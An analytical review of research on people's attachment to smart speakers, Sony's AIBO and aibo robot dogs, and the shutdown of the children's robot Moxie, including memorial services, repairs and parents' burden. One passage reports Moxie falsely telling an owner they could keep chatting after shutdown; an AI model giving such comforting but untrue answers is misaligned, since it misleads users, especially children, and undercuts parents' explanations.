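Mascheroni (2024), in *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface?*, avoided a sample of enthusiasts by accepting families whether or not they had a smart speaker. As part of a broader project on data and childhood, her team visited 20 families in and around Milan up to three times between late 2021 and early 2023. Each family had a child aged eight or younger. Nine families owned and used a speaker, two had given theirs up, and in two more the parents had separated and the children used a speaker only at their father's home.

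Mascheroni concludes that most people saw these speakers as another way to reach music, news and stories, not as new members of the family. A smaller group, mainly younger children, saw them as companions on a par with pets or toys. She contrasts this with a Chinese study by Wang and colleagues that described speakers as mediators or family members. That study analysed user-posted videos, and people are more likely to film unusual exchanges, such as a child arguing with a speaker, than routine ones, such as a parent setting a timer.

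How people saw a speaker depended on whether they thought of it as human-like and whether it did what they asked. The two are connected, because people who think of a speaker as human-like can put its failures down to stupidity or spite instead of a fault. One mother said that Alexa did not understand her and probably hated her. Another, annoyed with hers, called it "Alexa's maid". These women were joking, and giving the speaker a personality was a way to complain about it. Children could be matter-of-fact as well. A five-year-old boy asked Alexa who its parents were, learned that engineers had invented it, and told the interviewer that this was normal.

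Members of the same household could disagree about smart speakers. A ten-year-old girl said she would prefer Alexa to the family's Google speaker because Alexa sings its thanks when someone says they love it. Her seven-year-old sister thought that Google was male and knew more, and their 12-year-old brother said the two were the same. Claims that "the family" sees its speaker as an appliance or a friend often reflect the view of whoever answered the question.

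One of the Milan families provides a rough test of attachment. Between visits, it replaced its Google speaker with an Amazon Echo and moved the old one to the bathroom. The mother joked that with the Echo they finally had a woman who understood them. The family evidently wasn't attached to that particular Google speaker and preferred the new one.

In the other case, a mother bought an Echo so that her five-year-old son would stop taking her phone to play music. They fought over the songs every day, and he began to order her around the way he ordered the speaker. She was alarmed that he talked to it as if another person were in the house, so she put it in a drawer. Attachment research needs cases like this, in which a child is separated from a machine he treated as a person. But when the interviewer asked about it, the boy said that he had not liked the speaker either. He said it had played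 the wrong songs, "she" was stupid, and he had wanted to flush it down the toilet. He may have been trying to sound tough in front of his mother. Still, the case is a reminder that a child can personify a machine and despise it.

Misunderstandings of this kind were common. In the American families, parents spent the first two or three months helping children be understood, for example by showing them how to exaggerate their vowels when asking for Justin Bieber. Most children then managed alone, but in four families they still had to repeat or rephrase about 80% of their commands. Parents in these families worried that shouting at the speaker was affecting how their children spoke to people. One mother said her son now shouted at her if she did not listen, a kind of change that can happen even when a child does not care about the speaker.

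Families in Milan used their smart speakers less over time, as happened with the home robots. One six-year-old used to ask Alexa about the biggest animal in the world, but the family later asked such questions only rarely. Some habits did last long enough to become a small part of household life. In another family, a four-year-old boy took over his mother's job of asking the speaker about the weather each morning.

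### Students who scored a speaker as a friend

Adults may be reluctant to admit feeling friendly towards a speaker. *Long-Term Effects of Perceived Friendship with Intelligent Voice Assistants on Usage Behavior* (Wienrich, Carolus and colleagues, 2023) therefore looked for indirect signs of friendship. The researchers gave Amazon or Google speakers to 106 students who had never owned one. The final data came from 85 of them, aged 17 to 23, of whom 70 were women. The students kept the speakers for nine months, but the published results cover only about the first four, before the researchers began teaching the students new functions and assigning them games.

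The researchers asked the students directly to rate, from 1 to 7, how well five roles described their voice assistant. "Information source" averaged 6.06 and "entertainment provider" 5.54, while "companion" averaged 1.63 and "friend" 1.20.

The students also completed a questionnaire that measures friendship between people through qualities such as trust, openness and sharing, with the items adapted to voice assistants. The average score was 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 6. Wienrich and colleagues infer that people see voice assistants as friends far more than they admit or realise. This overstates the result, since 2.26 is well on the side of disagreement.

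The researchers then used the questionnaire scores to sort the students into a "friend" group of 40 and a "non-friend" group of 33. They checked the grouping by testing whether the two groups differed on the same scores, but a difference was certain because those scores had defined the groups. The "friend" group averaged only 2.82, so its members also mostly rejected the statements about friendship, though less firmly than the others did.

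The "friend" group's score had risen from 2.30 eleven weeks earlier, while the other group's had barely changed. Part of this rise may be due to the researchers grouping students by their later answers. Students who happened to answer warmly that day were more likely to be placed in the "friend" group and to have scored lower in the earlier survey. The average across both groups, which the grouping cannot affect, also rose, but only by about 0.2 points. To measure attachment, the researchers had students choose among pictures of two circles, with more overlap representing more closeness to the assistant. The "friend" group averaged 1.58, close to the minimum score of 1, and attachment did not increase over time in either group.

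Some differences are still hard to dismiss. In the 48 complete usage logs, members of the "friend" group said hello or goodbye to the assistant about nine times each, while the others did so less than once. They also continued to find the assistant stimulating as the others became bored. They were lonelier, trusted people less and were more afraid of closeness. They gave the speaker an average of 481 commands, compared with 398 from the others, but this difference could easily be chance, although the paper's abstract states that they used it more frequently. They were not significantly more interested in continuing to use a voice assistant after the study. Their warmth toward the assistant was largely separate from how much they used it, as with the woman in Lausanne who was fond of a Roomba she seldom ran.

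Misunderstood requests did not prevent this warmth. The "friend" group had at least as many of them as the other group, perhaps because its members spoke to the assistant in longer sentences.

### Who forms a relationship with a speaker

Griffin and Powell reviewed 30 papers on the social side of smart speakers and arranged the roles that users described on a "Parasocial Relationship Spectrum". From least to most parasocial, the roles are assistant, "quasi-other", companion, friend and lover. A quasi-other feels like a social presence, although the user remains aware that it is a machine. "Companion" appeared in 15 papers, "friend" in nine, "quasi-other" and "assistant" in six each, and "lover" in three.

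Griffin and Powell are surprised that so few papers describe the speaker as an assistant, given that companies sell it as one. There are probably so few because their search only found papers that mentioned companionship, socialising or something similar, so it would have missed most research on people who use a speaker as a kitchen timer. The figures also count papers, not people. Some of the evidence for "lover" comes from Amazon customer reviews, including one by a man who wrote, very likely as a joke, that he no longer needed to marry now that he had Alexa.

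The spectrum also confuses how human the speaker seems to someone with how much they care about it. Griffin and Powell place the quasi-other near the bottom because these users know they are talking to a machine. One such user said she knew this, "but it's just that I feel like it's somebody here with me". She might miss her speaker far more than the reviewer who joked about marrying his. Most of the Toronto families likewise kept a reading robot they knew was a machine. The spectrum is useful for describing what people call their speakers, but not for measuring how attached they are.

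There is also no reasonable estimate of how many people have such relationships, according to the review. In one analysis of 55,502 Amazon reviews, about 2,000 (3.6%) described something like a relationship with the speaker. Griffin and Powell think the share might be higher if researchers asked users directly. However, hardly any of the students called the assistant a friend when asked, which suggests otherwise.

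The papers most often link these relationships with living alone, isolation and older age, but the researchers had usually chosen to study these groups because they expected them to benefit. No study in the review sampled the general population to see who formed a bond. Interviewing only older people who live alone can show that some of them are fond of their speakers, but not whether they are fonder of them than other people are.

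Isolation is the more plausible of these explanations. The students in Wienrich's study were all 23 or younger, and the lonelier ones were warmer towards the assistant. The girl who named her speaker Ella was six and had lost her best friend. Older people may appear so often in this research because more of them are alone and because researchers often recruit them.

Eleven of the papers report that speakers reduced loneliness. In one of them, by Yan, Johnson and Jones, 15 people aged 75 or over who lived alone received an Amazon Echo. Those who talked to it more became less lonely over four weeks. The speaker may have helped them, or people who were already feeling better may have become more talkative.

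Fourteen of the 30 papers followed people for three weeks to 18 months. In all 14, the participants were new users who were given speakers, so the studies began when the novelty was strongest. Griffin and Powell found no study of older people who were established users. It is therefore unknown whether a speaker still comforts a lonely person after five years, although millions of people have owned one for at least that long.

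### From the old assistants to generative ones

In 2025 Amazon and Google began to replace their old voice assistants with Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, which use large language models and can hold open-ended conversations. The families and students in these studies all used the old assistants. Griffin and Powell searched the literature in February 2024, and Wald and colleagues finished their survey that June, so their research can't show how households reacted to the change. Posts by delighted or furious owners are only anecdotal evidence.

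The older studies suggest what may have limited attachment to smart speakers. Users in Griffin and Powell's review complained that the assistant repeated itself, could not refer to earlier conversations and was "the same for everyone". One American mother said that if her son asked about George Washington and then wanted to hear the birthplace again, he had to repeat the whole question. An assistant that remembers what people tell it removes some of these obstacles, and Wienrich and colleagues expect bonds to grow stronger as conversation becomes more natural. Older children may also find it harder to prove that the speaker is stupid, so they might believe in it for longer, or just decide that it is a cleverer machine.

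Most families probably have little reason to care whether a new assistant is the same Alexa, as long as it keeps up routines such as playing music and turning off the lights. For a child like the girl with the silk scarf, the speaker in the bedroom would look the same, but its voice or manner would have changed overnight. Researchers would need to interview such children before and after the switch to learn whether they notice and whether they mind.

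## The owners of Sony's AIBO robot dogs

Sony's AIBO is the best-known case of people mourning a household robot. The robot dog went on sale in June 1999 for 250,000 yen (more than $2,000 at the time), and the first 3,000 sold out in 20 minutes. *In Japan, robot dogs are for life* (Suzuki, 2015) reports that Sony sold more than 150,000 before ending production in 2006. The company closed its repair service, the AIBO Clinic, in March 2014. Less than a year later, a Buddhist priest chanted for the souls of broken AIBOs lined up on his temple's altar.

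*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites these ceremonies as evidence that ending a companion product has already harmed people. Some owners clearly suffered. But the ceremonies also had a practical purpose, and they don't reliably show how many owners grieved.

### A robot designed to seem alive

*Toward an Affective Sense of Life*, by the anthropologists White and Katsuno (2021), traces the ceremonies back to AIBO's design. Sony's engineers wanted the robot to have *seimeikan*, a "sense of life". They thought it had to surprise and amuse people as well as move in a lifelike way. They rewrote two of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics. AIBO still must not harm humans, but the law about obeying orders became one about loving its owners. Under the third law, AIBO had to put up with its owners' sloppy talk but should sometimes say something nasty back.

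The engineers gave AIBO a system of emotions based on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of basic emotions. They also programmed four stages of development, from infancy to adulthood, in which its behaviour changed according to its surroundings and how people treated it. Users of the old smart speakers complained that the assistant was the same for everyone, whereas Sony's *AIBO Brochure* promised a "truly unique individual" that would become "your best friend".

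Nobuyuki Norimatsu, a former Sony employee who later repaired AIBOs, thinks people loved them because they were disobedient. He told Satō, in *Remembering AIBO*, that the robot ignored its owner's orders at first and changed over the years, so owners felt as if they had brought up a child.

Sony had aimed AIBO at male technology enthusiasts in their thirties, but it also attracted women in their fifties and older. Owners dressed their robots and met to watch them play. Kubo's *Technology as Mediation* (2010) studied the engineers and the owners, and found that owners came to like AIBO for very different reasons than the engineers had expected. In *Plastic Comparison*, Kubo describes how people made sense of the robot by comparing it with a machine, a pet, a computer game and a family member.

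Owners went beyond AIBO's design. For example, when the robots' bodies began to break down, owners added death as a fifth life stage after adulthood. Sony's engineers had considered programming AIBO to die, but decided that this was a bad idea for an entertainment robot.

Online forums provide the best evidence of what owners thought of AIBO while Sony was still making it. *Hardware companions?* (Friedman, Kahn and Hagman, 2003) analysed 6,438 forum postings, written by 182 adult owners according to *Robotic Pets in Human Lives* (Melson, Kahn and colleagues, 2009). Of the forum members, 75% wrote about AIBO as a piece of technology, 60% as having mental states, 59% as a social partner and 49% as lifelike. These figures overlap, so many members must have thought of it as both a gadget and something with a mind. But they seldom wrote that it deserved respect, had rights or otherwise had moral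 standing.

People who write an average of 35 messages about a robot dog are enthusiasts, so the percentages would be lower among all buyers. The combination of views still helps explain what came later, because someone who thinks a robot has feelings of a sort, but no rights, can be sad when it breaks and still let an engineer take it apart.

### Repairs and donor robots

White and Katsuno write that Sony stopped servicing AIBOs when it discontinued them in 2006, but Suzuki and Satō both date the end of repairs to 2014. Satō adds that no spare parts were left by then. Owners therefore had about eight years when they could not buy a new AIBO but could still get an old one repaired.

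Kamino, Šabanović and Jung (2024), in *The Lifecycle of Social Robots*, interviewed Norimatsu and Emiko Norimatsu, who run the repair company A-FUN. He founded it in 2011 to fix out-of-warranty Sony products and staffed it with former Sony technicians. When an owner asked the company to fix an AIBO, nobody there had worked on one, and they had no parts or plans. The repair took four months. Word spread, and by February 2015 more than 180 robots were on the waiting list.

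Hideko Mori, 70, had owned her AIBO for about eight years and enjoyed talking to it. When it stopped moving in May 2014, she wrote to a former Sony engineer in the robot's voice, asking whether it had to die because it could not walk. He referred her to A-FUN, which returned the robot in working order two months later. Mori told Suzuki that she had never thought there was a limit to its life.

Emiko Norimatsu recalled that other owners also believed an AIBO could not die, because it was a machine and someone could always replace the parts. Sony's announcement in 2006 shocked them, and many threw out their broken robots before A-FUN began its repairs. Some may have grieved and seen no point in keeping a dead robot, while others may have seen it as just a broken gadget.

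Nobody made the parts any more, so A-FUN had to take them from other AIBOs. It needs five or six donor robots to refurbish one. A-FUN bought old robots at internet auctions until owners began to donate theirs. A few of the first donors gave up one of their own AIBOs so that A-FUN could mend others, and described this as shedding blood. Later, many of the robots came from people whose parents had died and who felt guilty about putting a parent's beloved AIBO out with the burnable rubbish.

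These repairs are better evidence of attachment than the ceremonies. A-FUN warns customers that a repair can cost as much as $700, will take at least two weeks and may fail. An owner who only wanted a robot dog could have bought a second-hand AIBO at auction instead of waiting months for A-FUN. Some customers insisted on keeping the scratches on the robot's body. Emiko Norimatsu said these customers saw the scratches as proof of a shared life, and that without them the robot became "a different entity from their cherished companion".

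The scratches mattered to these owners, which is the clearest sign in the AIBO record that a bond was specific to one robot, as Ainsworth's criteria require. The count of days together mattered in much the same way to the older person whose robot had been replaced by researchers.

However, this evidence comes from someone who sells repairs, and her customers are the owners who cared enough to pay for them. A-FUN had repaired 400 AIBOs, according to Satō, out of the 150,000 sold.

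### What happened at the temple

A-FUN's staff did not like dismantling robots that people had treasured, and wanted to show the robots respect first. Norimatsu asked Bungen Ōi, the head priest of Kōfuku-ji, a temple in Isumi, east of Tokyo, to hold a memorial service. The first took place in January 2015, for 17 robots according to Satō and 19 according to Suzuki. After that, A-FUN and the temple held another service whenever they had collected about a hundred robots.

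The rite is called *kuyō*. Japanese people have held such services for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, and they also hold them for dolls. Satō explains that a *kuyō* lets an object's soul depart, so that the owner can dispose of the object without lingering attachment. Newspapers called the AIBO services funerals, but they also gave owners a respectable way to get rid of a robot.

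White attended the sixth service, in April 2018. The 109 robots sat on a three-tiered altar covered in white linen, facing about 50 people. Each AIBO at these services wears a tag with its family's name, and A-FUN's staff lift the robots' heads so they look straight ahead. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, then moved along the row with prayer beads to free the spirits from their mechanical bodies. He read a prayer he had written, which mentions Alfred Nobel's dynamite and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra, with two robot dogs assisting. Afterwards, A-FUN's employees, who outnumbered the owners, packed the AIBOs into boxes and sent them to the service centre for parts.

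White noticed soft smiles on people's faces. Ōi told Suzuki that he was thrilled by the "interesting mismatch" between advanced technology and an old ritual. He has offered the robots pliers and circuit testers in place of fruit. His prayer mentions a spirit "seemingly within the machine", and White and Katsuno chose "seemingly" because the Japanese wording leaves open whether there is one. They argue that amusement was central to the services. The people they spoke to enjoyed the idea that a robot might be both artificial and alive, and felt no need to decide which it was.

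White and Katsuno do not think this playfulness made the care less sincere, and they are probably right, since people tell jokes at human funerals too. But it makes the ceremonies hard to interpret, because someone smiling in the temple could be a bereaved owner, an engineer, or a visitor who had come to see a robot recite a sutra.

Owners' vocabulary is also hard to interpret, because companies supply much of it. Elena Knox and Katsumi Watanabe reported in a 2018 study of the rites that A-FUN's staff say "surgery" instead of "repair". Emiko Norimatsu said that the company chose the word "donation" so that customers would not feel they were discarding their robots. When one of Sony's newer robots is away for repair, the owner's phone app shows it with an ice pack on its head, so an owner who says that her dog is in hospital may just be repeating what the app shows. One woman told Kamino and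 colleagues that she often worried about what would happen to the family's robot dog after her death, then laughed and added that she turned it on and off whenever it suited her.

### The argument about animism

Shinto holds that spirits or gods can take the form of rivers, trees and mountains, and Japanese Buddhism has similar ideas, so it might seem natural for Japanese people to mourn a machine. Japanese roboticists often explain the country's interest in robots in a similar way. If they are right, we can learn little from the AIBO case about people elsewhere.

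White and Katsuno reject this explanation. People in Japan have disagreed about whether objects have spirits since at least the medieval period, and scholars have linked the growth of memorial services in the late 20th century to temples' need for new income. A single ancient belief cannot explain a practice that changes with the economy. White and Katsuno also agree with critics who object to the idea that Japanese people share one uniform culture and way of thinking.

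Their interviews provide a more interesting objection to the animism explanation, which holds that the belief comes first and leads to the feeling for the robot. Ōi had learned as a student that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have the Buddha-nature, but he said he never understood this until AIBO made him feel it. Another interviewee, a technology consultant named Matsunaga, said he thought his possessions had spirits because he wanted to think so, which sounds more like a choice than an inherited creed.

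White and Katsuno argue that people learn to sense life in a machine by spending time with it and playing along, and that robot companies encourage this because it sells robots. They are unwilling to explain this sense of life as simply a universal human response to clever engineering.

This account fits the evidence better than animism does, but it relies on a small and unusual group. White and Katsuno mostly quote priests, engineers and robot enthusiasts with a professional interest, and few ordinary owners. Ōi does not fully agree with White and Katsuno. In his prayer, he credits a "sensibility particular to Japanese" that might save civilisation.

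A-FUN could adapt an existing Japanese service for needles and dolls to AIBO, but people can mourn machines without such a tradition. Kamino and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts about machines that had stopped working, including the home robots Jibo and Kuri and the Mars rover Opportunity. People mourned them in language similar to what they use for living things. Hsu, in *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity*, also sees the AIBO services as partly Japanese and partly an expression of more universal tendencies. To find out how much culture adds to the grief, researchers would have to compare owners in several countries after the same loss.

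### How common and how deep the grief was

*In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* (Burch, 2018) reports that about 800 AIBOs had been given a funeral service by April 2018. That is roughly 0.5% of all AIBOs sold, but the share of owners who grieved could be higher or lower.

Some of the 800 robots came from people who had inherited them and may never have cared for them, and some owners had more than one AIBO. But the most attached owners may be missing from the count, because donating a robot meant letting A-FUN dismantle it. Emiko Norimatsu said some people preferred to keep a broken AIBO on display. Others had thrown theirs away years before the first service. A-FUN now arranges funerals for 60 to 70 robots a year and says demand is higher.

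Attendance is also weak evidence of owners' attachment. If about 50 people came in 2018 and A-FUN's staff outnumbered the owners, there were fewer than 25 owners for 109 robots. Most of the robots probably had nobody there who had lived with them. But an owner's absence doesn't prove indifference. Burch reports that the services are closed to the public and that employees stand in for the robots' families. Isumi is also far from much of Japan.

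The depth of the grief is even harder to judge, because none of these studies measured owners' distress before and after Sony closed the clinic, or checked on them a year later. Emiko Norimatsu reports that owners were usually positive after a ceremony and glad that their robots could be of use. The ceremony may have helped, or the owners who agreed to donate may already have been at peace with the loss. Mori's distress seems to have ended when A-FUN repaired her robot, so her case shows how she felt about the prospect of losing her AIBO, but not how long mourning lasts.

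*Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Development for Social Robots* reports a later survey that asked 78 AIBO owners why they had kept their robots for so many years. It has a similar limitation, because the owners were recruited from an active online community and people who had lost interest were unlikely to be there. The survey can explain devotion, but it cannot show how rare it is.

The AIBO record therefore shows that some people became attached to one particular robot, spent effort and money to keep it, and were distressed when they thought it was beyond repair. If paying for a repair counts as evidence of attachment, a few hundred cases are well supported. The funerals don't show what share of owners felt this way. The home studies of other robots, in which only a minority formed a bond, are a better guide to that.

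### The new aibo and its withdrawal

Sony brought the robot back in January 2018 under the lower-case name aibo. Norimatsu believes that the memorial services and their publicity contributed to this decision, and White and Katsuno agree. Fortune's *Sony Is Bringing Back Its Robot Dog a Decade After Retiring It* (2017) instead attributes the decision to Sony's wish to rebuild its reputation for innovation after years of restructuring. Both explanations may be true, but the first comes from Norimatsu, who organised the services.

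The new model sold 20,000 units in its first six months. Unlike the old one, it connects to a cloud service that stores its memories. Izumi Kawanishi, who ran Sony's robotics business, suggested in an interview that aibo's "essence" is stored on the company's servers.

In 2023, Kamino and colleagues interviewed 13 people who owned an aibo or another recent companion robot. One woman had chosen an aibo over a real dog because she feared the grief of a pet's death. Now she feared losing the robot, and her greatest fear was that Sony might end its support. Some owners were stocking up on spare parts. Most of the 13, many of them older people, worried more about what would happen to the robot if they died first. Three friends had promised to look after one another's aibos.

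On 25 June 2026, Sony announced that it would stop selling aibo in Japan once stocks ran out. The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026) reports that the company described this as part of a "review" of its business. Sony said it would continue to offer repairs, replacement parts and cloud plans, and it planned to keep selling the robot in the United States.

Even so, some fans were upset. CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy ‘aibo’* (2026) quotes one who had been in a daze since reading the news. Another merely suggested making the next model smaller and shaped like a cat. *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that by late November all the robots had sold out and Sony was no longer making them.

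The same story describes a "foster parent" programme that Sony launched in 2023, following A-FUN's example. Owners who have to part with an aibo can donate it to Sony, which repairs it and places it in a hospital or care facility. At a hospital in Kawasaki, near Tokyo, an aibo keeps patients company during long waits and helps persuade reluctant children to be examined. T3's *Sony creates Battersea Dogs Home style adoption scheme for old Aibo dogs* reports that if a donated robot is too damaged to rehome, Sony uses it to repair others.

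| | Old AIBO, 2006–2014 | New aibo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of sales | 2006 | Announced for Japan in June; all sold out by late November |
| Sony's repairs | Continued until March 2014 | Continuing |
| Spare parts | Gone by 2014 | Still available |
| Sony's servers | Not needed for the robot to work | Store the robot's memories |
| Robots that owners could not keep | Many thrown away; later, donations to A-FUN | Sony's adoption programme |

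Owners are better off this time because they know that Sony will keep repairing their robots, and those who cannot keep one have somewhere to send it. But it is too early to say that Sony has handled the end of the product better overall. Sony also kept repairing the old model after production ended in 2006, and A-FUN's waiting list formed only after those repairs stopped. If Sony supports the new model for as long as it supported the old one, repairs will end in about 2034.

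If Sony ends support for the new aibo, its owners may have fewer options than A-FUN's customers had, because an independent repairer could fix the robot's legs but could not replace Sony's cloud service. Owners of the children's robot Moxie, which also relied on its maker's servers, have already faced this problem.

According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Sony starts 'foster parent' program for Aibo*, Sony wipes a robot's data before passing it on through the adoption programme, so the hospital receives the body without the history. Owners who loved the body may be happy to think of it cheering up children in a waiting room, but those who think of the memories as the real aibo have still lost their pet.

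Kamino and colleagues met one family who had chosen to erase those memories. A man had taken over his mother's aibo, which was with her in her last moments in a hospital room closed to human visitors. He looked like her, and the robot mistook him for her and came to him every day as if searching for her. He and his wife found this so painful that they reset it. It now has a different birthday, but they still play with it at the hour when his mother used to.

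## The shutdown of the children's robot Moxie

Moxie was a small blue robot that held open-ended conversations with children aged five to ten. Its maker, Embodied, released it in 2020 and announced in December 2024 that the company was closing and the robots would soon stop working. Moxie needed remote servers to talk, and Embodied could no longer pay for them. Most of the robots stopped working even though they had nothing wrong with them, whereas the owner of a broken AIBO could look for someone to repair it.

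Moxie is the closest link between household robots and AI companions. It was a physical robot kept in the living room, like AIBO, but it talked using a large language model on remote servers, as Replika and ChatGPT do.

### A household robot that talked like a chatbot

Paolo Pirjanian, the chief executive of Embodied, had been chief technology officer of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, and AppleInsider lists Sony among Embodied's investors. Moxie was 15 inches tall, with big green eyes and a face that showed emotions. It told jokes and played Simon Says, and many owners had long, rambling conversations with it, according to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*. The first robots reached buyers in March 2021 for nearly $1,500 (Fortune, 2021), plus about $40 a month after the first year. By late 2024 the price was $799.

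At its launch, Moxie sounded less dependent on its maker than it turned out to be. IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning* reported that 90% of the processing took place on the robot. In *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (2020), the company promised that raw video would never leave the robot. These were assurances about privacy, and parents could not tell from them whether Moxie would work on its own. By 2024, it relied on OpenAI's models for conversation, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*.

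Pirjanian knew before the shutdown that children might become fond of Moxie. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, he said that children could very easily think of the robot as "a real being". Embodied wanted it to be lifelike enough to hold a child's interest, but not so lifelike that children took it for human. Adults also used Moxie for company. Fortune (2022) reported that a 30-year-old with depression and no friends wrote to Embodied that "Moxie keeps me going".

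The comparison with AI companions is limited because most Moxie users were children. Their parents had bought the robot, could watch how they used it and were there to explain the shutdown. An adult who loses a companion on a private phone may have nobody to explain the loss, and may not want to tell anyone about it. Moxie's body also stayed in the house after it stopped talking, whereas a companion app leaves no physical object behind.

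### From the closing notice to OpenMoxie

Embodied had counted on an investment round that fell through at the last minute. Pirjanian blamed a key investor, while AppleInsider blamed the cost of running the language model. Both explanations can be true, because a company that pays for every conversation needs steady funding.

In its *Closing FAQs*, which it emailed to customers and posted online, Embodied told owners that their robots would probably stop working within days, although it did not know the exact date. Moxie would not function without the cloud. Warranties, repairs, the parents' app and customer support would also end, according to Techdirt's *Startups Implosion Will Render $800 Emotional Support Robots For Children Into Useless Bricks*.

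Embodied told most owners that it was "unable" to refund them because of its finances and coming dissolution. It had still been selling the robot, so some families had owned theirs for only a short time. Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust* reports that the company could do nothing for people who had bought a Moxie on a payment plan, so some of them may have kept paying for a robot that no longer spoke. Amazon, which could afford to be more generous, promised customers a $2,349.99 refund and a $300 credit when it discontinued its Astro robot that year, according to Popular Science.

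Embodied provided a letter from the "G.R.L. (Global Robotics Lab)" to help parents break the news in an "age-appropriate way". Moxie could still talk, so a child could also ask the robot about the shutdown. Popular Science describes an adult owner named Heather who asked Moxie whether she should keep it on her shelf once it was off. Moxie responded positively, saying "that way we can keep chatting and have fun together". When she told it that she loved it, it said it loved her too and asked whether she wanted to share a memory before they said goodbye.

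The answer about the shelf was kind but false. An adult would probably see it as a chatbot's mistake, but a six-year-old might wait for the robot on the shelf to start talking. Parents who had just explained that Moxie would stop working would then have had to contradict the robot.

The shutdown came later than the notice had suggested. Owners offered to pay much higher subscriptions, asked Embodied to publish its software and, according to Pirjanian, proposed buying the company. Later in December, Embodied announced that some of its former engineers were working on OpenMoxie, a server program that owners could run at home, OSnews reported. In its *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told owners that the program was ready and that the company's own servers would close by 30 January 2025.

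Families had about eight weeks before the shutdown, but at first they thought they had a few days. Some children may therefore have said a tearful goodbye in early December to a robot that still worked at New Year. A firm date would have let parents plan the farewell.

OpenMoxie restored some of the robot's functions. The table compares the original service with the program described in DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's code and instructions.

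| | Embodied's service | OpenMoxie |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Through Embodied's cloud | A simpler chat service, through the owner's paid OpenAI account |
| Activities | Full set | Daily Missions, Reading and Wild Workout, among others; no Ocean Explorer, Animal Faces or Story Maker |
| Parents' controls | Phone app | A web page, where parents can also write simple conversations |
| Equipment | The robot and Wi-Fi | The robot, Wi-Fi and a home computer running the server |
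| Help | Company staff | Other owners, mainly on Reddit |

To set it up, a parent had to install a program called Docker, type commands into a terminal window and open an OpenAI account. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* explains that owners also had to install a particular update from Embodied on the robot before the servers closed. A family that had said goodbye to Moxie in December and put it away could easily have missed the deadline.

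No one has published a count of the robots that OpenMoxie kept working, and one would be hard to make because owners run the program at home and Embodied had no support staff left to ask them. Six Degrees of Robotics suspects that many owners missed the update or could not manage the installation. *Technogrief*, a CCCB Lab essay on the shutdown, describes the owners' Reddit forum as full of pleas for technical help and people trying to provide it. Because installing OpenMoxie took skill as well as devotion, even an exact count would be a poor measure of how many children were attached to their robots.

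Even with OpenMoxie, Moxie still depended on remote servers. The robot's speech now came through the owner's OpenAI account, so a change there could silence or alter it again. The new chat service was also simpler, so a child might have found that the restored robot talked differently. Interviews with these families could have shown whether children noticed the difference and whether they preferred an altered Moxie to a silent one.

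### The work that fell to parents

In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) examined Embodied's public communications and owners' online reactions. They point out that companies often carefully design a robot's first days in a home to encourage a bond, but give much less thought to its last days. Embodied had no structured process for the shutdown, so the emotional, technical and explanatory work fell on parents.

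The timeline shows how these jobs interfered with each other. A parent had to comfort a child without knowing whether Moxie would last two more days or two more months. After the engineers announced OpenMoxie, the parent also had to decide whether to mention it. A child who heard about it might stop grieving in the hope of keeping the robot, then lose it a second time if the installation failed. In its release notice, Embodied did not guarantee that the program would work and told owners that they used it at their own risk.

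Cagiltay and colleagues propose "ethical sunsetting", in which companies plan a robot's final interactions as deliberately as its first. They also offer a redesigned ending for Moxie that is meant to support "healthy emotional detachment". The proposal is sensible, and parts of it need not cost much. Embodied could have prepared the letter, the software update and honest answers about the shutdown while it still had money and staff. It could not have done much of this in its last week, so a company has to plan the ending when it launches the product.

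*Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) describes the scripted goodbye of Jibo, an earlier home robot. When its servers were about to close, Jibo told its owners, thanked them for having it around and danced one last time. Unlike Moxie's reply to Heather, this at least prepared people for the robot's silence. But Jibo also said it had enjoyed their time together and asked owners to say hello for it to the more advanced robots of the future. A speech like that could help a child say goodbye, or it could convince the child that a friend with feelings is about to die. Nobody has tested which effect is stronger, so it is too early to recommend a robot's farewell speech for every child. Telling children truthfully when the robot will shut down is probably safer.

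### Whom 72 Americans held responsible

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, asked 72 US adults open-ended questions about who was to blame for the children's suffering and whether the service should continue. The participants, recruited online with quotas for gender, politics and parental status, first watched a four-minute film edited from four videos that showed distressed children. The researchers chose these from 11 relevant videos of the shutdown that they found by searching TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in August 2025.

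Participants blamed the company most often, but also developers, marketers, parents and the government. Some thought that a firm selling a friend to children had a duty to manage its money well. Others blamed the design. One participant thought it "insane" that developers had coded the robot "to more or less simulate death". Moxie fell silent because it no longer had servers, not because Embodied had programmed a death scene. Still, the participant had a point, because the developers could have included a few activities that worked offline, such as recorded stories and games, even if a $799 robot probably couldn't run a language model by itself.

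Parents wrote about how to help a child through the loss, for example with a gradual phase-out or a counsellor, and one compared it to the death of a pet. Non-parents were more likely to ask why anyone had bought the robot, and one wanted the children to have human friends or a dog.

Democrats tended to blame the company and favoured legislation or government support. Republicans put more of the blame on parents, who they thought should not have let a child depend on a robot, and preferred market solutions. One Republican suggested that customers pay $10 a month to keep Moxie running. Embodied charged $39 a month in 2022, which suggests that participants knew little about the business. Independents and others divided the blame between parents and the company.

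These group differences are only suggestive. If the quotas produced three political groups of equal size, each had about 24 people. Yang and colleagues report themes and quotations but no statistical test of whether the groups differed. One researcher did the initial coding, and the team then sorted the answers by party and parental status before looking for patterns in each group. Someone who knows which answers come from Republicans may more easily notice the ones about personal responsibility.

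The film probably also affected the answers. Participants had just watched four upsetting clips, and the question presupposed that the children had suffered. A film of families who calmly recycled the robot might have led participants to blame everyone less. The study is useful as a list of the duties people think of when they see a child in distress, but it does not show how the US public would divide them.

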